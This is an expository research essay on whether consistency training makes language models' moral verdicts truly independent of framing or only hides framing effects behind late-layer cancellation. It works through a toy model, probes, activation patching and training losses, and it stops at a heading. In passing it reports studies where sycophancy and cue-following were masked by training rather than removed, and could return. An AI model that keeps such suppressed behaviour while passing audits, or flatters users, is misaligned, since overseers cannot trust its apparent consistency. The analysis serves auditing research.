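# Telling grounded moral agreement from suppressed variation by looking inside language models

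## Two causes of the same moral verdict

When a user describes a quarrel or a hard choice and asks a large language model who was in the wrong, the verdict depends partly on how the user tells the story. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge everyday dilemmas. Retelling the dilemmas from another point of view flipped 24.3% of the verdicts, while trivial edits flipped 7.5%. Developers can train a model to give the same verdict however the user words the case. If the training works, the model may now be relying on the same facts each time. Or the wording may still sway an evaluation inside the network, and later steps may cancel the effect before the model answers. The answers alone don't show which has happened, so researchers look at the numbers the model computes before it answers.

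*Decoded but Unused* (2026), an anonymous workshop paper on moral framing, takes an example from *Game of Thrones*. A servant dies holding a door shut so that the household he has served all his life can escape. In the sympathetic telling, he is loyal and brave, and holds the door without hesitation while a girl he has looked after since her childhood flees. In the condemning telling, the household exploits a man who can barely speak and leaves him to the attackers. Suppose a model is asked whether these actions were justified, and it says yes to the sympathetic telling and no to the condemning one. Its developers then train it for consistency, and afterwards it says no to both.

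Each telling is a *frame*, a description of a dilemma that changes the wording, viewpoint or emphasis but should keep the morally relevant facts the same. Those facts, such as who is harmed or what someone promised, are the *considerations*. The two versions of the servant's story don't fully meet this standard, because only the condemning version mentions that he did not understand the request and could not have refused it. Consent matters morally, so a model that answers the two differently may be responding to the difference in facts as well as the difference in tone.

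*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) comes closer to changing only the framing. It keeps the facts of each scenario constant and varies the proposal that the model must agree or disagree with. In one scenario, a family could rob a store to pay for their daughter's surgery. One proposal is that they should rob the store, and another is that they should save their daughter even if it means robbing the store. The same verdict here means the same stance on the robbery. Two of the four templates are negations, so a model must switch from "agree" to "disagree" on those to keep the same verdict.

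The model that now answers no to both tellings shows *grounded agreement* if the same considerations determine its verdict each time. It shows *suppressed variation* if it still computes an evaluation that depends on the frame, but a later part of the network masks or cancels that evaluation before the output. A model can also become consistent by learning a *fixed answer*, a response that no longer depends on the considerations at all. For example, a model that condemned every act in every story would be consistent across frames, but its verdicts would be useless as advice.

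*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, points out that two models with identical behaviour can run on very different computations, one on features that generalise and the other on brittle shortcuts. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about moral audits, that an auditor can't tell from a thoughtful-sounding answer whether the decision depended on ethically relevant information, or what the model would have answered under a wording nobody tried.

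### From text to verdict

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of *layers* then refines these vectors one layer after another (the small model in *Decoded but Unused* has 34). The vectors along the way are the model's *activations*. Layers don't replace each other's work. Each one adds its result to a running vector at each token, the *residual stream*, so that after layer L the running vector is

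h(L) = h(0) + u(1) + u(2) + … + u(L)

where h(0) is the token's starting vector and u(k) is whatever layer k added. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, as Barez and colleagues also do.) This sum is the reason to take suppressed variation seriously as a mechanism. An early layer can add a frame-dependent evaluation, and a late layer can add its negative. The answer then comes out clean although the evaluation sat in the stream for most of the way.

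At the end, the network converts the running vector into a score for every possible next token. On a yes-or-no question, the verdict depends on the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". The *judgment direction* is the direction in activation space that raises one of these scores relative to the other. The model's *internal leaning* at a given layer is how far the activations there already favour one verdict before the model has produced an answer.

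This research often uses three tools. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that learns to read some property, such as the frame, from the activations. *Activation patching* replaces activations in one run of the model with those from another run. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. A researcher copies one activation from the Eiffel Tower run into the Colosseum run. If the model then outputs Paris, that activation was enough to change the answer, and if it still outputs Rome, the relevant information was elsewhere. *Ablation* removes a component or a direction, or replaces it with its average, to find out what depended on it. Patching and ablation can support claims about causes because they change the computation, while a probe only reads from it.

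### A toy model

Suppose the untrained model scores an act at m + 3f and classifies it as justified if the score is above zero. Here m is the weight of the considerations, positive if they favour the act and negative if they count against it, and f is the frame, +1 for sympathetic and −1 for condemning. If the considerations count mildly against the act, with m = −1, the sympathetic frame gives −1 + 3 = +2 and the condemning frame gives −1 − 3 = −4, so the verdict changes with the frame.

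If we train the model until it outputs −1 under both frames, at least three different networks would meet that target. An *ignoring* model gives f no weight and outputs m. A *cancelling* model computes m + 3f as before, then subtracts 3f in a late layer. A *constant* model outputs −1 regardless of the case. In the table, the number before the slash is for the sympathetic frame and the number after it is for the condemning frame.

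| Model | Leaning midway, m = −1 | Output, m = −1 | Output, m = +2 | Output without the late subtraction, m = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | +2 / −4 | +2 / −4 | +5 / −1 | +2 / −4 |
| Ignoring (grounded agreement) | −1 / −1 | −1 / −1 | +2 / +2 | −1 / −1 |
| Cancelling (suppressed variation) | +2 / −4 | −1 / −1 | +2 / +2 | +2 / −4 |
| Constant (fixed answer) | −1 / −1 | −1 / −1 | −1 / −1 | −1 / −1 |

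Raising m to +2 exposes the constant model. In the servant's story, this might mean adding that he understood the danger and volunteered. The ignoring and cancelling models both move to +2, while the constant model still returns a condemning verdict. An auditor can run this test without looking inside the network, and it is worth doing because reframing alone cannot detect a fixed answer.

But changing the facts does not separate the ignoring model from the cancelling one. Both output exactly m for every m and every f, so no question within the toy world could tell them apart. Removing the late subtraction does tell them apart, because the cancelling model's outputs return to +2 and −4, while the ignoring model has no such step and its outputs stay the same. In a real network, the subtraction is unlabelled and may not sit in one place, and most of the difficulty is in finding it.

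Real models will not divide neatly between these two causes. Training might only shrink the frame's weight, say from 3 to 0.5. The outputs at m = −1 are then −0.5 and −1.5. Both give the same verdict, so an auditor who records only yes or no will miss that the frame still affects the output score. A network might also compute m + 3f midway and then overwrite the result with −1, which gives it both a fixed answer and a suppressed frame effect.

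### Encoding, leaning and output

The ignoring model may still represent the frame. Its residual stream could store f separately from the score, and a probe on that part of the stream would then identify the frame every time. The probe would do equally well on the cancelling and the constant model. The information has legitimate uses, such as matching the tone of the reply or summarising whose side the narrator took. We therefore need to establish separately whether the network *encodes* the frame, whether the frame shifts its internal *leaning*, and whether the frame affects the *output*. A successful probe for the frame establishes only the first.

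*Decoded but Unused* reports a case in which a model encodes how a moral dilemma is framed, but the framing has no detectable effect on its judgment. The study gave the same 100 dilemmas to two versions of one small model, Gemma-3-4B. The pretrained version has only learned to continue text, while the instruction-tuned version has further training as a chatbot. A probe told sympathetic from condemning framing with similar accuracy in both, 92% in the pretrained version and 97% in the tuned one. Yet switching from the condemning to the sympathetic frame shifted the yes-minus-no score by only 0.04 in the pretrained version, indistinguishable from zero, and by 12.18 in the tuned one.

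The probe could identify the frame in the pretrained model, but the answer did not change with it. I would not conclude more than that from the pretrained number. A model without chatbot training may not treat the final question as a request for a verdict, in which case its score would hardly move for any reason. The frames also differ somewhat in the facts they mention, so the probe may be detecting some of those facts.

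Studies of non-moral tasks support the same conclusion. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a probe read a conversation partner's level of expertise best at layer 8, while interventions began to affect the model's behaviour only near layer 36. That result comes from one model and 28 synthetic base conversations. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. Probes could read the count from some late activations, but patching those activations no longer changed the answer. Patching some middle-layer activations did change the answer, although probes recovered little from them. If moral framing behaves similarly, a probe's success or failure isn't enough to show whether the framing affects a model's verdict.

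A shift in leaning is better evidence than encoding alone, because it shows that the frame pushes the model towards a verdict. But the shift may not reach the output. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10. In the table's cancelling model, for example, the leaning moves from +2 to −4 while the output stays the same. To establish suppressed variation, a researcher needs both a shift midway through the model and an intervention that lets that shift affect the answer.

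Calling agreement grounded means claiming that the considerations determine the verdict, and finding them in the model's activations isn't enough to show this. Dasdan and colleagues recorded which neurons were active in one model on 54 moral prompts, and automatically generated descriptions marked about 5% of the recorded neurons as related to ethics. They point out that this small share doesn't show that ethics plays a small role, and that a neuron's high rank among the active ones doesn't show that it has much causal effect.

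### Why the cause matters

If the ignoring and cancelling models give identical answers, it is fair to ask why anyone should care which one they have. The trouble is that the cancelling model depends on its correction working. Suppose a new wording still pushes the evaluation by 3f, but the late layer recognises it only partly and removes a share c of the push. The output is then m + 3(1 − c)f. At m = −1, the sympathetic frame flips the verdict once c drops below two thirds. At m = −2 the verdict survives until c drops below one third. Close cases go first, and those are the ones where people are most likely to want advice. (A real model that ignores the trained frames has no guarantee either, since an unfamiliar way of telling the story could influence it by another route. But it has no old frame effect waiting behind a correction.)

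Most of the evidence that trained-away behaviour can return concerns non-moral behaviour. Jain, Kirk, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found that further training rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. It typically added a thin "wrapper" over them, and a few more training steps on a related task were enough to revive what the wrapper had covered. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports a similar result for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are mistaken. Later training made the habit much rarer but masked the circuit behind it instead of removing it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) found hiring biases of up to 7.6% in realistic contexts despite instructions against bias, while editing the model's activations typically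 kept them below 2.5%. Because the remedy that failed was a prompt, this result is weaker evidence about training.

The closest match is *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026). Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way to inputs that differ only in a feature that should not matter. The study applied four such methods to two small models that answered multiple-choice questions. The feature was a hint such as "I believe the answer is B", which always came before the question during training. All four methods weakened the hint's effect, but when the hint moved to the end of the prompt, two of them removed less than a tenth of its harmful effect. The attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) that had passed the hint along before training still accounted for most of the remaining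 errors.

For those two methods, the change sat mainly in layers before the heads in question, which looks more like turning a signal down early than subtracting it late, as in the cancelling model. The practical worry is the same, because the pathway survived and a change of position was enough to reactivate it. It is uncertain whether moral framing would behave like this. A hint is one short sentence in one place, while a frame runs through the whole story, so its effect may be harder for training to cancel and any remainder harder for a researcher to find.

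## How framing changes a moral verdict inside a language model

Training can only hide a framing effect that the model already had. The first step is therefore to take a model that nobody has trained for consistency and find out how much the framing of a case changes its verdict, and where in the network that happens.

### How far the telling moves the verdict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote the posts in eleven ways, and four other models judged every version, choosing among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or no verdict. This produced about 129,000 judgments. Two people checked 100 of the rewrites and found that all of them kept the core conflict intact.

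Models that sample their answers with some randomness will sometimes give different verdicts on identical text. The study measured this by running each original post three times and counting the posts whose three verdicts did not all match.

| Model | Three runs on the same text disagreed | Verdict flipped after a trivial edit | Verdict flipped after a new point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% |
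| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% |

The paper treats the effect of trivial edits as noise, which is a little generous. Its noise figure comes from disagreement among three runs, which have more chances to disagree with each other than one new verdict has to differ from the majority. Even so, the edits' effect exceeds the noise figure for GPT-4.1 and Claude. This doesn't cast doubt on the point-of-view effect, which exceeds the noise figure by at least 13 percentage points in every model.

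The change in point of view may not explain the whole effect. Retelling the post in the third person flipped 27.3% of verdicts, but 21.3% flipped when the story stayed in the first person and only the forum's vocabulary was removed, for instance by changing "AITA for…" to "Am I at fault for…". The paper also describes its evaluation prompts as tailored to each format, and changing the instructions alone can change verdicts. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions, flipped 22.5%. Models that reason at length before answering were only slightly more consistent, flipping 19.4% of verdicts in a similar test.

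When the models received no instructions and could reply freely, 55.0% of verdicts changed, and the share that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of this change is measurement error, because a classifier had to infer each verdict from a page of advice. Two human annotators who tried the same task agreed on only 66.1% of the replies.

The flips concentrate in close cases, as we would expect from the toy model with m + 3f. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped 54.0% of the time by the paper's main count (another passage gives 30.2%), compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. In one post, the narrator's girlfriend gets anxious after caffeine, and he questions her when she asks for Earl Grey. Three of the four models at first blamed no one, but three of the four blamed him after the rewrite replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything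 wrong here". An auditor who tests consistency mainly on clear-cut cases will therefore find little variation, whether or not the model is suppressing any.

### Changes that should move the verdict

Sensitivity to wording isn't always a defect. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models 302 dilemmas about whether to keep or break a moral rule, and changed each dilemma in up to three ways. They spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the narrator's family. Most models became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Each result averages over three question formats and both answer orders, so formatting can't explain the shifts.

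The vivid description is almost a frame, since it mostly adds emphasis. Replacing strangers with family changes a consideration, at least for anyone who thinks people owe more to their families. Spelling out the benefit falls between the two, because a careful reader could have inferred it. A developer who trained a model to answer identically across all three would remove some undue influence but also some moral sense. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, respondents shifted most when family was involved (12.2 points) and least when the text spelled out consequences (8.3 points). Most of the models responded most strongly to consequences. Sauter and Schirmer did not include a control with morally irrelevant changes, so we can't separate proper from improper sensitivity in their figures.

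Social pressure is a clearer case of undue influence. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports that social framing alone can shift models' moral outputs, including in harmful directions.

Sauter and Schirmer also showed that a researcher can remove this sensitivity by editing the model's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they took the difference in activations between the changed and original versions of each dilemma, then averaged these differences, giving more weight to dilemmas where the change had moved the answer. They added or subtracted multiples of the resulting vector at a single layer between 14 and 22. Subtracting enough of it removed the shift and eventually reversed it, and lowered scores on general benchmarks by 1 to 3 points. The layers before the subtraction still compute what they did before, so the steered model is a hand-built version of the cancelling model.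 This shows that suppressed variation on moral questions is at least possible in a real network, but not whether training produces it.

### From frame to answer in one small model

Behavioural tests cannot show where in the network a frame takes effect. *Decoded but Unused*, which compares Gemma-3-4B before and after chatbot training, is the fullest attempt to find out. The detailed figures come from the version under review for a workshop. The programme of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has the same abstract and lists the authors as Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz.

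Half of the 100 dilemmas come from *Game of Thrones* and half from *Attack on Titan*. Each has a sympathetic, a condemning and an abstract telling of 400 to 900 characters. The model reads one telling, and its yes-minus-no score is measured at the last token. In the tuned model, this score averages about −12 for the condemning tellings, −8 for the abstract ones and +0.1 for the sympathetic ones. The model condemns by default, and a sympathetic telling brings the average case roughly to the boundary between yes and no.

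The 12.18 mentioned in the previous section is the average difference between scores under the sympathetic and condemning framings. The scores are logarithms of odds, so a shift of 12.18 multiplies the odds of "Yes" over "No" by nearly 200,000. A minority of very large shifts raises the average, but the median shift of 6.83 still multiplies the odds by about 900. A verdict flips only when the score crosses zero, and the paper reports the size of the shifts but not how many verdicts flipped.

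The pretrained model's average shift of 0.04 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.16. An interval that narrow over 100 dilemmas implies that individual shifts typically differed from the average by only about 0.6, so the average isn't hiding large shifts in opposite directions. It is still unclear whether the pretrained model was answering the question at all. A control that changed the facts, say by turning a rescue into a betrayal, would help. If the score stayed flat there too, its flatness across frames would mean very little.

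To see how the frame relates to the verdict inside the network, the paper compares two directions in activation space. The *frame direction* at layer L, F(L), is the average activation on sympathetic tellings minus the average on condemning ones. The judgment direction, J, is the output vector for "Yes" minus the output vector for "No". The comparison is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(L) = F(L) · J / (|F(L)| |J|)

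If layer L fed directly into the output, switching the frame would change the yes-minus-no score by |F(L)| × |J| × cos(L), ignoring the final rescaling. If the cosine were zero, the frame could change the activations a lot without changing the score.

In the pretrained model, the cosine stays within 0.05 of zero at all 34 layers and is 0.04 at layer 25. In the tuned model, it stays below 0.05 up to layer 22, climbs to 0.31 at layer 25 and then falls. Two random directions in this model's 2,560-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, and word pairs with no evaluative meaning, such as "north" and "south", reach about 0.05 in the tuned model. The peak of 0.31 is well above both values. The abstract reports that the alignment is 8.4 times larger after tuning, but the exact ratio isn't very meaningful because the pretrained model's 0.04 is close to noise.

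### Why a readable frame may have no influence

As noted in the previous section, a probe can identify the frame even when the model's verdict doesn't depend on it. For example, suppose an activation has two coordinates, (+1, −2) for the sympathetic telling and (−1, −2) for the condemning one, and the verdict score equals the second coordinate. A probe on the first coordinate identifies the frame every time, but the score is −2 for both tellings.

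Probe accuracy was at least 85% at every layer in both versions of Gemma, so an auditor with only the probe results would have thought the two models nearly alike.

A cosine near zero doesn't prove that the frame has no influence, because later layers can read the frame from one direction and write its effect into another. In three tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) found one direction that tracked whether a text reasoned from rules or from consequences, and a nearly perpendicular one that tracked whether the judgment was favourable. Intervening on the first direction still had a large effect on the models' behaviour. That direction separates styles of moral reasoning, which aren't quite frames in the sense used here, but the geometry is the same. The claim that the pretrained Gemma doesn't use the frame therefore has to rest on the flat score, with the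 small cosine adding only a little support.

### Tracing the route

The interventions in *Decoded but Unused* concern the tuned model. In the patching experiment, the authors run the model on one telling, save the residual stream at the last token as it enters layer 20, and write it into a run on the other telling. They measure how much of the difference between the two scores this transfers:

R = (patched score − receiving score) / (source score − receiving score)

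The patch copies an activation from the source run into the receiving run. An R of 0 means the patch had no effect, and an R of 1 means it transferred the whole difference.

On the 83 dilemmas whose two scores were at least 2 apart, patching from the condemning run into the sympathetic one gave R = 0.885, while the reverse gave 0.521. For a dilemma that scores +0.1 when told sympathetically and −12 when told to condemn, like the averages above, the condemning patch would lower +0.1 to about −10.6, nearly the full effect of the frame. The sympathetic patch would raise −12 only to about −5.7, still a firm "No". The authors attribute the difference to the model's default, since one patch pushes towards condemnation and the other away from it.

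On the 65 dilemmas whose scores were at least 4 apart, the figures fall to 0.787 and 0.234. If these are averages, the 18 excluded dilemmas must have averaged more than 1.2 in one direction and more than 1.5 in the other. A ratio above 1 means that more than the whole difference was transferred, which can happen when the denominator is small. The stricter figures are therefore probably the better guide. By those figures, the last token's activation at layer 20 carries most of the condemning effect but only about a quarter of the sympathetic one. Attention heads in higher layers may bring in the rest from the story's tokens.

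The next experiment removed directions from the residual stream and measured how much of the 12.18 shift disappeared. It first removed the four directions that captured the most variation across dilemmas in the differences between sympathetic and condemning activations. It then removed the same four with any component along the judgment direction taken out, and then the judgment direction alone.

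| Removed from the residual stream | Layer 20 | Layer 25 | Layer 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment direction only | 20% | 65% | 81% |
| Four frame directions | 76% | 99% | 94% |
| Four frame directions without their judgment component | 82% | 82% | 52% |
| Four random directions (largest effect in 20 tries) | 23% | 5% | 29% |

At layer 20, removing the judgment direction reduces the shift no more than removing random directions does. Removing the frame directions eliminates most of the shift, even when they have no component along the judgment direction. The frame therefore already affects the eventual answer at this layer, although the activations do not yet lean towards a verdict. By layer 28, the judgment direction alone accounts for most of the effect. An auditor who measured this model's internal leaning at layer 20 would find almost none and might wrongly conclude that the frame was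 harmless.

The table also helps explain a puzzling result from an earlier version of the project. *Shingeki no Features*, which used 40 of the dilemmas, found that pushing activations along the average frame direction recovered less than 5% of the gap between the verdicts. The frame apparently acts along several directions that differ from case to case, and averaging them loses much of the effect. The cosine relies on the same kind of average, so it reflects the direction of the typical difference between tellings, which may be a poor guide to what changes the answer in any one dilemma.

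### Heads that push against the frame

Attention heads carry much of the frame's effect on the verdict. Each head's contribution was measured by taking the average difference between its outputs on sympathetic and condemning tellings, then calculating how far that difference points along the judgment direction. The strongest heads are in layers 23 and 24, just below the layer where the cosine peaks. When the telling is sympathetic, some heads push the model towards "Yes" and others push it away. The output of selected heads was then replaced with its average over the dataset.

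Averaging out the ten heads that contributed most to the shift reduced it by 59%, from 12.18 to 5.04. Averaging out ten random heads from the same layers left it at about 12.4. Averaging out the ten heads that most opposed the shift increased it to 14.65. Averaging out both groups together gave 7.51, which matches the sum of their separate effects to two decimal places. This is surprising because the network's later layers are not linear.

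The opposing heads are the most interesting part of the study for telling grounded from suppressed agreement. No one had trained this model to be consistent across these frames, yet some of its heads already cancel part of the frame's effect. The share of the push that they remove, c in the previous section's notation, is about 0.17 (2.47 out of 14.65). Training for consistency could make the model agree across frames by strengthening these heads roughly sixfold, which would leave the original push in place. It could instead weaken the heads that transmit the frame, and the answers might look the same.

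Finding opposing heads in a consistency-trained model would therefore not show that training taught it to suppress anything. A researcher would have to compare those heads before and after training, and check that removing them brings back more of the frame effect after training than before.

### How far the Gemma result carries

The tellings of an *Attack on Titan* dilemma, like those of the servant's story, differ in the facts they report. In the dilemma, a man unleashes a weapon against the rest of the world. He narrates the sympathetic telling and insists that there was no other way. The abstract telling states that a smaller demonstration would have been enough. The condemning telling, narrated by a refugee boy whom the weapon kills, mentions neither claim. Some unknown part of the 12.18 may therefore be a response to considerations. In that case, training a model to ignore the difference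 would partly train it to ignore evidence.

Two controls narrow the possible explanations for the shift, though neither makes the facts equal across framings. On ten dilemmas with matched length, register and emotional vocabulary, the shift was still 10.78 and was positive in every dilemma. Replacing the names in 40 *Attack on Titan* dilemmas with neutral labels lowered the shift from 8.96 to 6.19, so the model's memory of the series may contribute to it.

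The sympathetic telling also backfired in 17 of the 100 dilemmas, including 15 in which a wrongdoer tells the story in the first person and justifies himself. Without those 15, the average shift in Gemma rises to 15.22. The paper doesn't make clear whether every wrongdoer-narrated case backfired or whether the authors removed only the ones that did. If they removed only those, part of the rise comes from the selection. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found a weaker version of the backfiring on Reddit posts, where self-justifying lines made the models slightly more likely to blame the narrator.

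The judgment direction also has a weakness, because it depends on the question. The frame direction aligns with "Yes" against "No" at 0.31, but only at 0.09 with "right" against "wrong" and at 0.07 with "justified" against "unjustified", barely above the 0.05 for "north" against "south". The authors conclude that the frame affects the model's general sense of evaluation. The numbers fit at least as well with the frame making the model say yes to this particular question. Negated questions, like those in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, would distinguish these explanations. If the frame changes the model's evaluation of the act, a sympathetic telling should push the model towards "No" when it is asked whether the act was wrong.

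The behavioural effect extends beyond Gemma-3-4B. All ten tuned models in the study, from 2 to 32 billion parameters, gave higher scores to the sympathetic tellings, with increases from 3.60 (Llama-3.1-8B) to 17.75 (Qwen-2.5-32B). The cosine does not predict the size of the shift. Llama's cosine peaks at 0.25, not far below Gemma's 0.31, but its shift is less than a third as large. The ten heads leave about 41% of the shift in Gemma unexplained, so the study presents them as a route rather than a complete circuit.

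The claim that chatbot training connects an existing frame representation to the verdict rests on one pair of models, because only one of the ten was tested alongside its pretrained version. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* supports part of the claim. It examined 13 open models and found a shared set of directions for moral endorsement that already exists after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, reshapes these directions, while later training on people's preferences does not. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) points to a more modest change. Across its comparisons of pretrained and tuned models, the way moral effects divide among the attention heads hardly changed, though the change in their total size ranged from a 48% drop in a 1-billion-parameter model to a 20% rise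 in a 14-billion-parameter one. That study compared morally charged sentences with control sentences, so it does not contradict the Gemma result, but its findings make it risky to assume that tuning generally builds a route where none existed.

### Moral vocabulary among the most active neurons

Dasdan and colleagues audited neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without using probes or interventions. They took their neuron descriptions from Transluce, a platform that also ranks neurons by how strongly they activate relative to their own usual extremes. The prompts included 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The rest were classic dilemmas, policy questions, questions about ethics itself and role-playing scenarios.

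The share of neurons with an ethics-related description was similar for every type of prompt, but these neurons ranked higher on the trolley problems. The first such neuron typically came third in the list for trolley problems and ninth for the other prompts. Explicit moral language alone did not raise their rank. On a prompt that asked the model to rank moral values such as care and fairness, the first ethics-related neuron came 78th. The paper suggests that a task's surface vocabulary or format may determine which groups of neurons rank highest, and that the answer then forms within that context.

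This shows that the prominence of ethics-related neurons varies with the kind of task, but not that it varies with the frame. In the closest thing to a controlled comparison, the authors varied either the device that diverts the trolley or the identity of the people on the tracks, and they detected no difference in how high the ethics-related neurons ranked. Even those variations are not pure reframings, since some of the devices involve deception or bribery. The contrast between trolley problems and other prompts also depends heavily on a single neuron whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people. When the authors removed its ethics label, the typical position of the first ethics-related neuron on the trolley problems fell from third to sixth or seventh.

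Of the model's 31 trolley answers in the audit, 19 recommended diverting the trolley, one recommended against it and 11 made no clear recommendation. With five wealthy people on the main track and one homeless person on the other, the model chose to do nothing, and with the groups swapped it chose to pull the lever. Each verdict comes from a single sampled answer, and the neuron data come from separate runs of the same prompts, so the audit cannot link any verdict to the neurons behind it. A later study could change the activity of the highest-ranked neurons and test whether the verdict on the homeless person changes.

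## Training for consistency in outputs and in activations

What consistency training compares partly determines whether it strengthens the heads that oppose the frame or weakens the ones that carry it. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) compares the model's answers, while activation consistency training (ACT) compares its activations. Researchers have tested both mainly on sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse), so applying the results to moral framing is an extrapolation.

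Both methods start from pairs of prompts. The *clean* prompt asks a question plainly, and the *wrapped* prompt adds something that should not affect the answer. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the question is what 2 + 2 makes, and the wrapped prompt begins with the user saying that they like answer A, which is wrong. Both methods use the model's own behaviour on the clean prompt as the standard, so nobody has to write a correct answer.

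### BCT: matching the answers

Chua and colleagues introduced BCT to reduce biases such as sycophancy. Before training, the model answers every clean prompt and the developer stores the answers. The developer then shows the model each wrapped prompt and trains it to produce the stored answer. For an answer y of T tokens, the loss is

BCT loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(y(t) | wrapped prompt, y(1), …, y(t−1))

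The sum runs over the answer's tokens. The loss is low when the model, given the wrapped prompt, is likely to write each token of the stored answer. After each small batch of pairs, the training algorithm computes how the loss changes with each trainable weight and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Irpan and colleagues go through the data once.

Suppose we apply BCT to the toy model, which scores an act at m + 3f. The clean prompt has no frame, so f = 0. With m = −1, the model scores the act at −1 and answers "No", but the sympathetic frame (f = 1) raises the score to +2. If the answer is a single token, the loss for "No" is log(1 + e^score), which is 2.13 at +2 and 0.31 at −1. Training lowers the score under the frame, and it can do so through any weight that affects the score, early or late in the model. The ignoring model and the cancelling model both reach a loss of 0.31, so BCT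 doesn't favor either one.

The constant model also reaches 0.31 on this case. BCT penalises a fixed "No" only when some of the stored answers are "Yes". This penalty could be weak for a model like Gemma-3-4B, whose default verdict is condemnation, because a fixed "No" would probably match most of its stored answers.

BCT therefore constrains only the text of the response, not anything before it. It also discourages the model from mentioning the frame in its reasoning, because the stored answers never mention it. A later method, rate matching, tries to avoid this.

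### ACT: matching the activations

ACT runs the original model on the clean prompt and records the residual stream at every layer. It then runs the model in training on the wrapped prompt and penalises the squared distance between the two sets of activations:

ACT loss = average over t and L of |h(t, L; wrapped) − h₀(t, L; clean)|²

Here t is a token, L is a layer, and h₀ comes from the model before training. The clean activations are a fixed target, so training can only move the wrapped activations towards them.

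The comparison needs matching tokens in the two prompts. Training on all positions proved unstable, so Irpan and colleagues compare only the longest stretch of identical tokens at the end of both prompts. In the arithmetic example, this stretch is the question and its options. The loss doesn't include the model's response.

In the toy model, we can treat the score as the whole activation and compare it at two layers, midway and at the end. The clean value is −1 at both. Under the sympathetic frame, the cancelling model has +2 midway and −1 at the end, so the squared distances from the clean values are 9 and 0, which average to an ACT loss of 4.5. The ignoring model has a loss of 0. In theory, ACT therefore favours the ignoring model, while BCT favours neither.

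But ACT penalises even a harmless encoding of the frame. If the ignoring model also stores the frame in a separate coordinate that never affects the verdict, that coordinate is 0 on the clean prompt and 1 under the sympathetic frame, so the loss rises from 0 to 1.

ACT can also leave a harmful frame effect in place. Its loss, the squared distance between two activations, weights all directions equally, and the judgment direction is only one among thousands. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss is 400 and the frame shifts the leaning by 2, which contributes 4 to the total. Training could remove the other 396, cutting the loss by 99%, and the frame would still shift the leaning by 2.

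The restriction to shared tokens matters more for moral dilemmas than for arithmetic, because two tellings of the servant's story share little beyond the final question. ACT would not constrain the activations over the story, so the model could still evaluate the servant differently in each telling. Attention heads could then use that evaluation when the model writes its answer.

### Matching MLP states and attention patterns

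Each layer of the network combines attention heads with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each token separately. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, introduced a training method for each part. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the activations inside the MLP, and attention consistency training (AttCT) compares how each head distributes its attention:

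MLPCT loss = average over t and L of 1 − cos(a(t, L; wrapped), a(t, L; clean))

AttCT loss = average over t, L and heads of JSD(A(clean), A(wrapped))

In the MLPCT loss, a is the vector of activations inside the MLP. In the AttCT loss, A lists the share of a head's attention that goes to each token. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are identical.

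Both methods train only small additions to the attention weights and keep the MLPs frozen, so MLPCT can succeed only by changing what the attention heads pass to the MLPs. Because the cosine ignores length, a wrapped activation that points the same way as the clean one but is twice as long has a loss of zero. AttCT constrains a head's attention pattern but not the vectors the head reads, so if the vector at a shared token already carries the frame, the head can copy it onwards without changing its attention pattern.

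One of the study's experiments suggests that a loss may need to constrain only part of the network to make answers consistent. On Gemma-3-4B, a user's wrong suggestion originally raised the chance of the model choosing that answer by 52 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. AttCT cut this to 0.5 points when applied at every layer, and to less than 0.1 when applied only to the last quarter of the layers. In the second case, the loss ignored attention patterns in the first three quarters of the network. This doesn't show that the earlier layers kept a hidden leaning, but the loss didn't directly penalize one.

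### Moral dilemmas have no clean prompt

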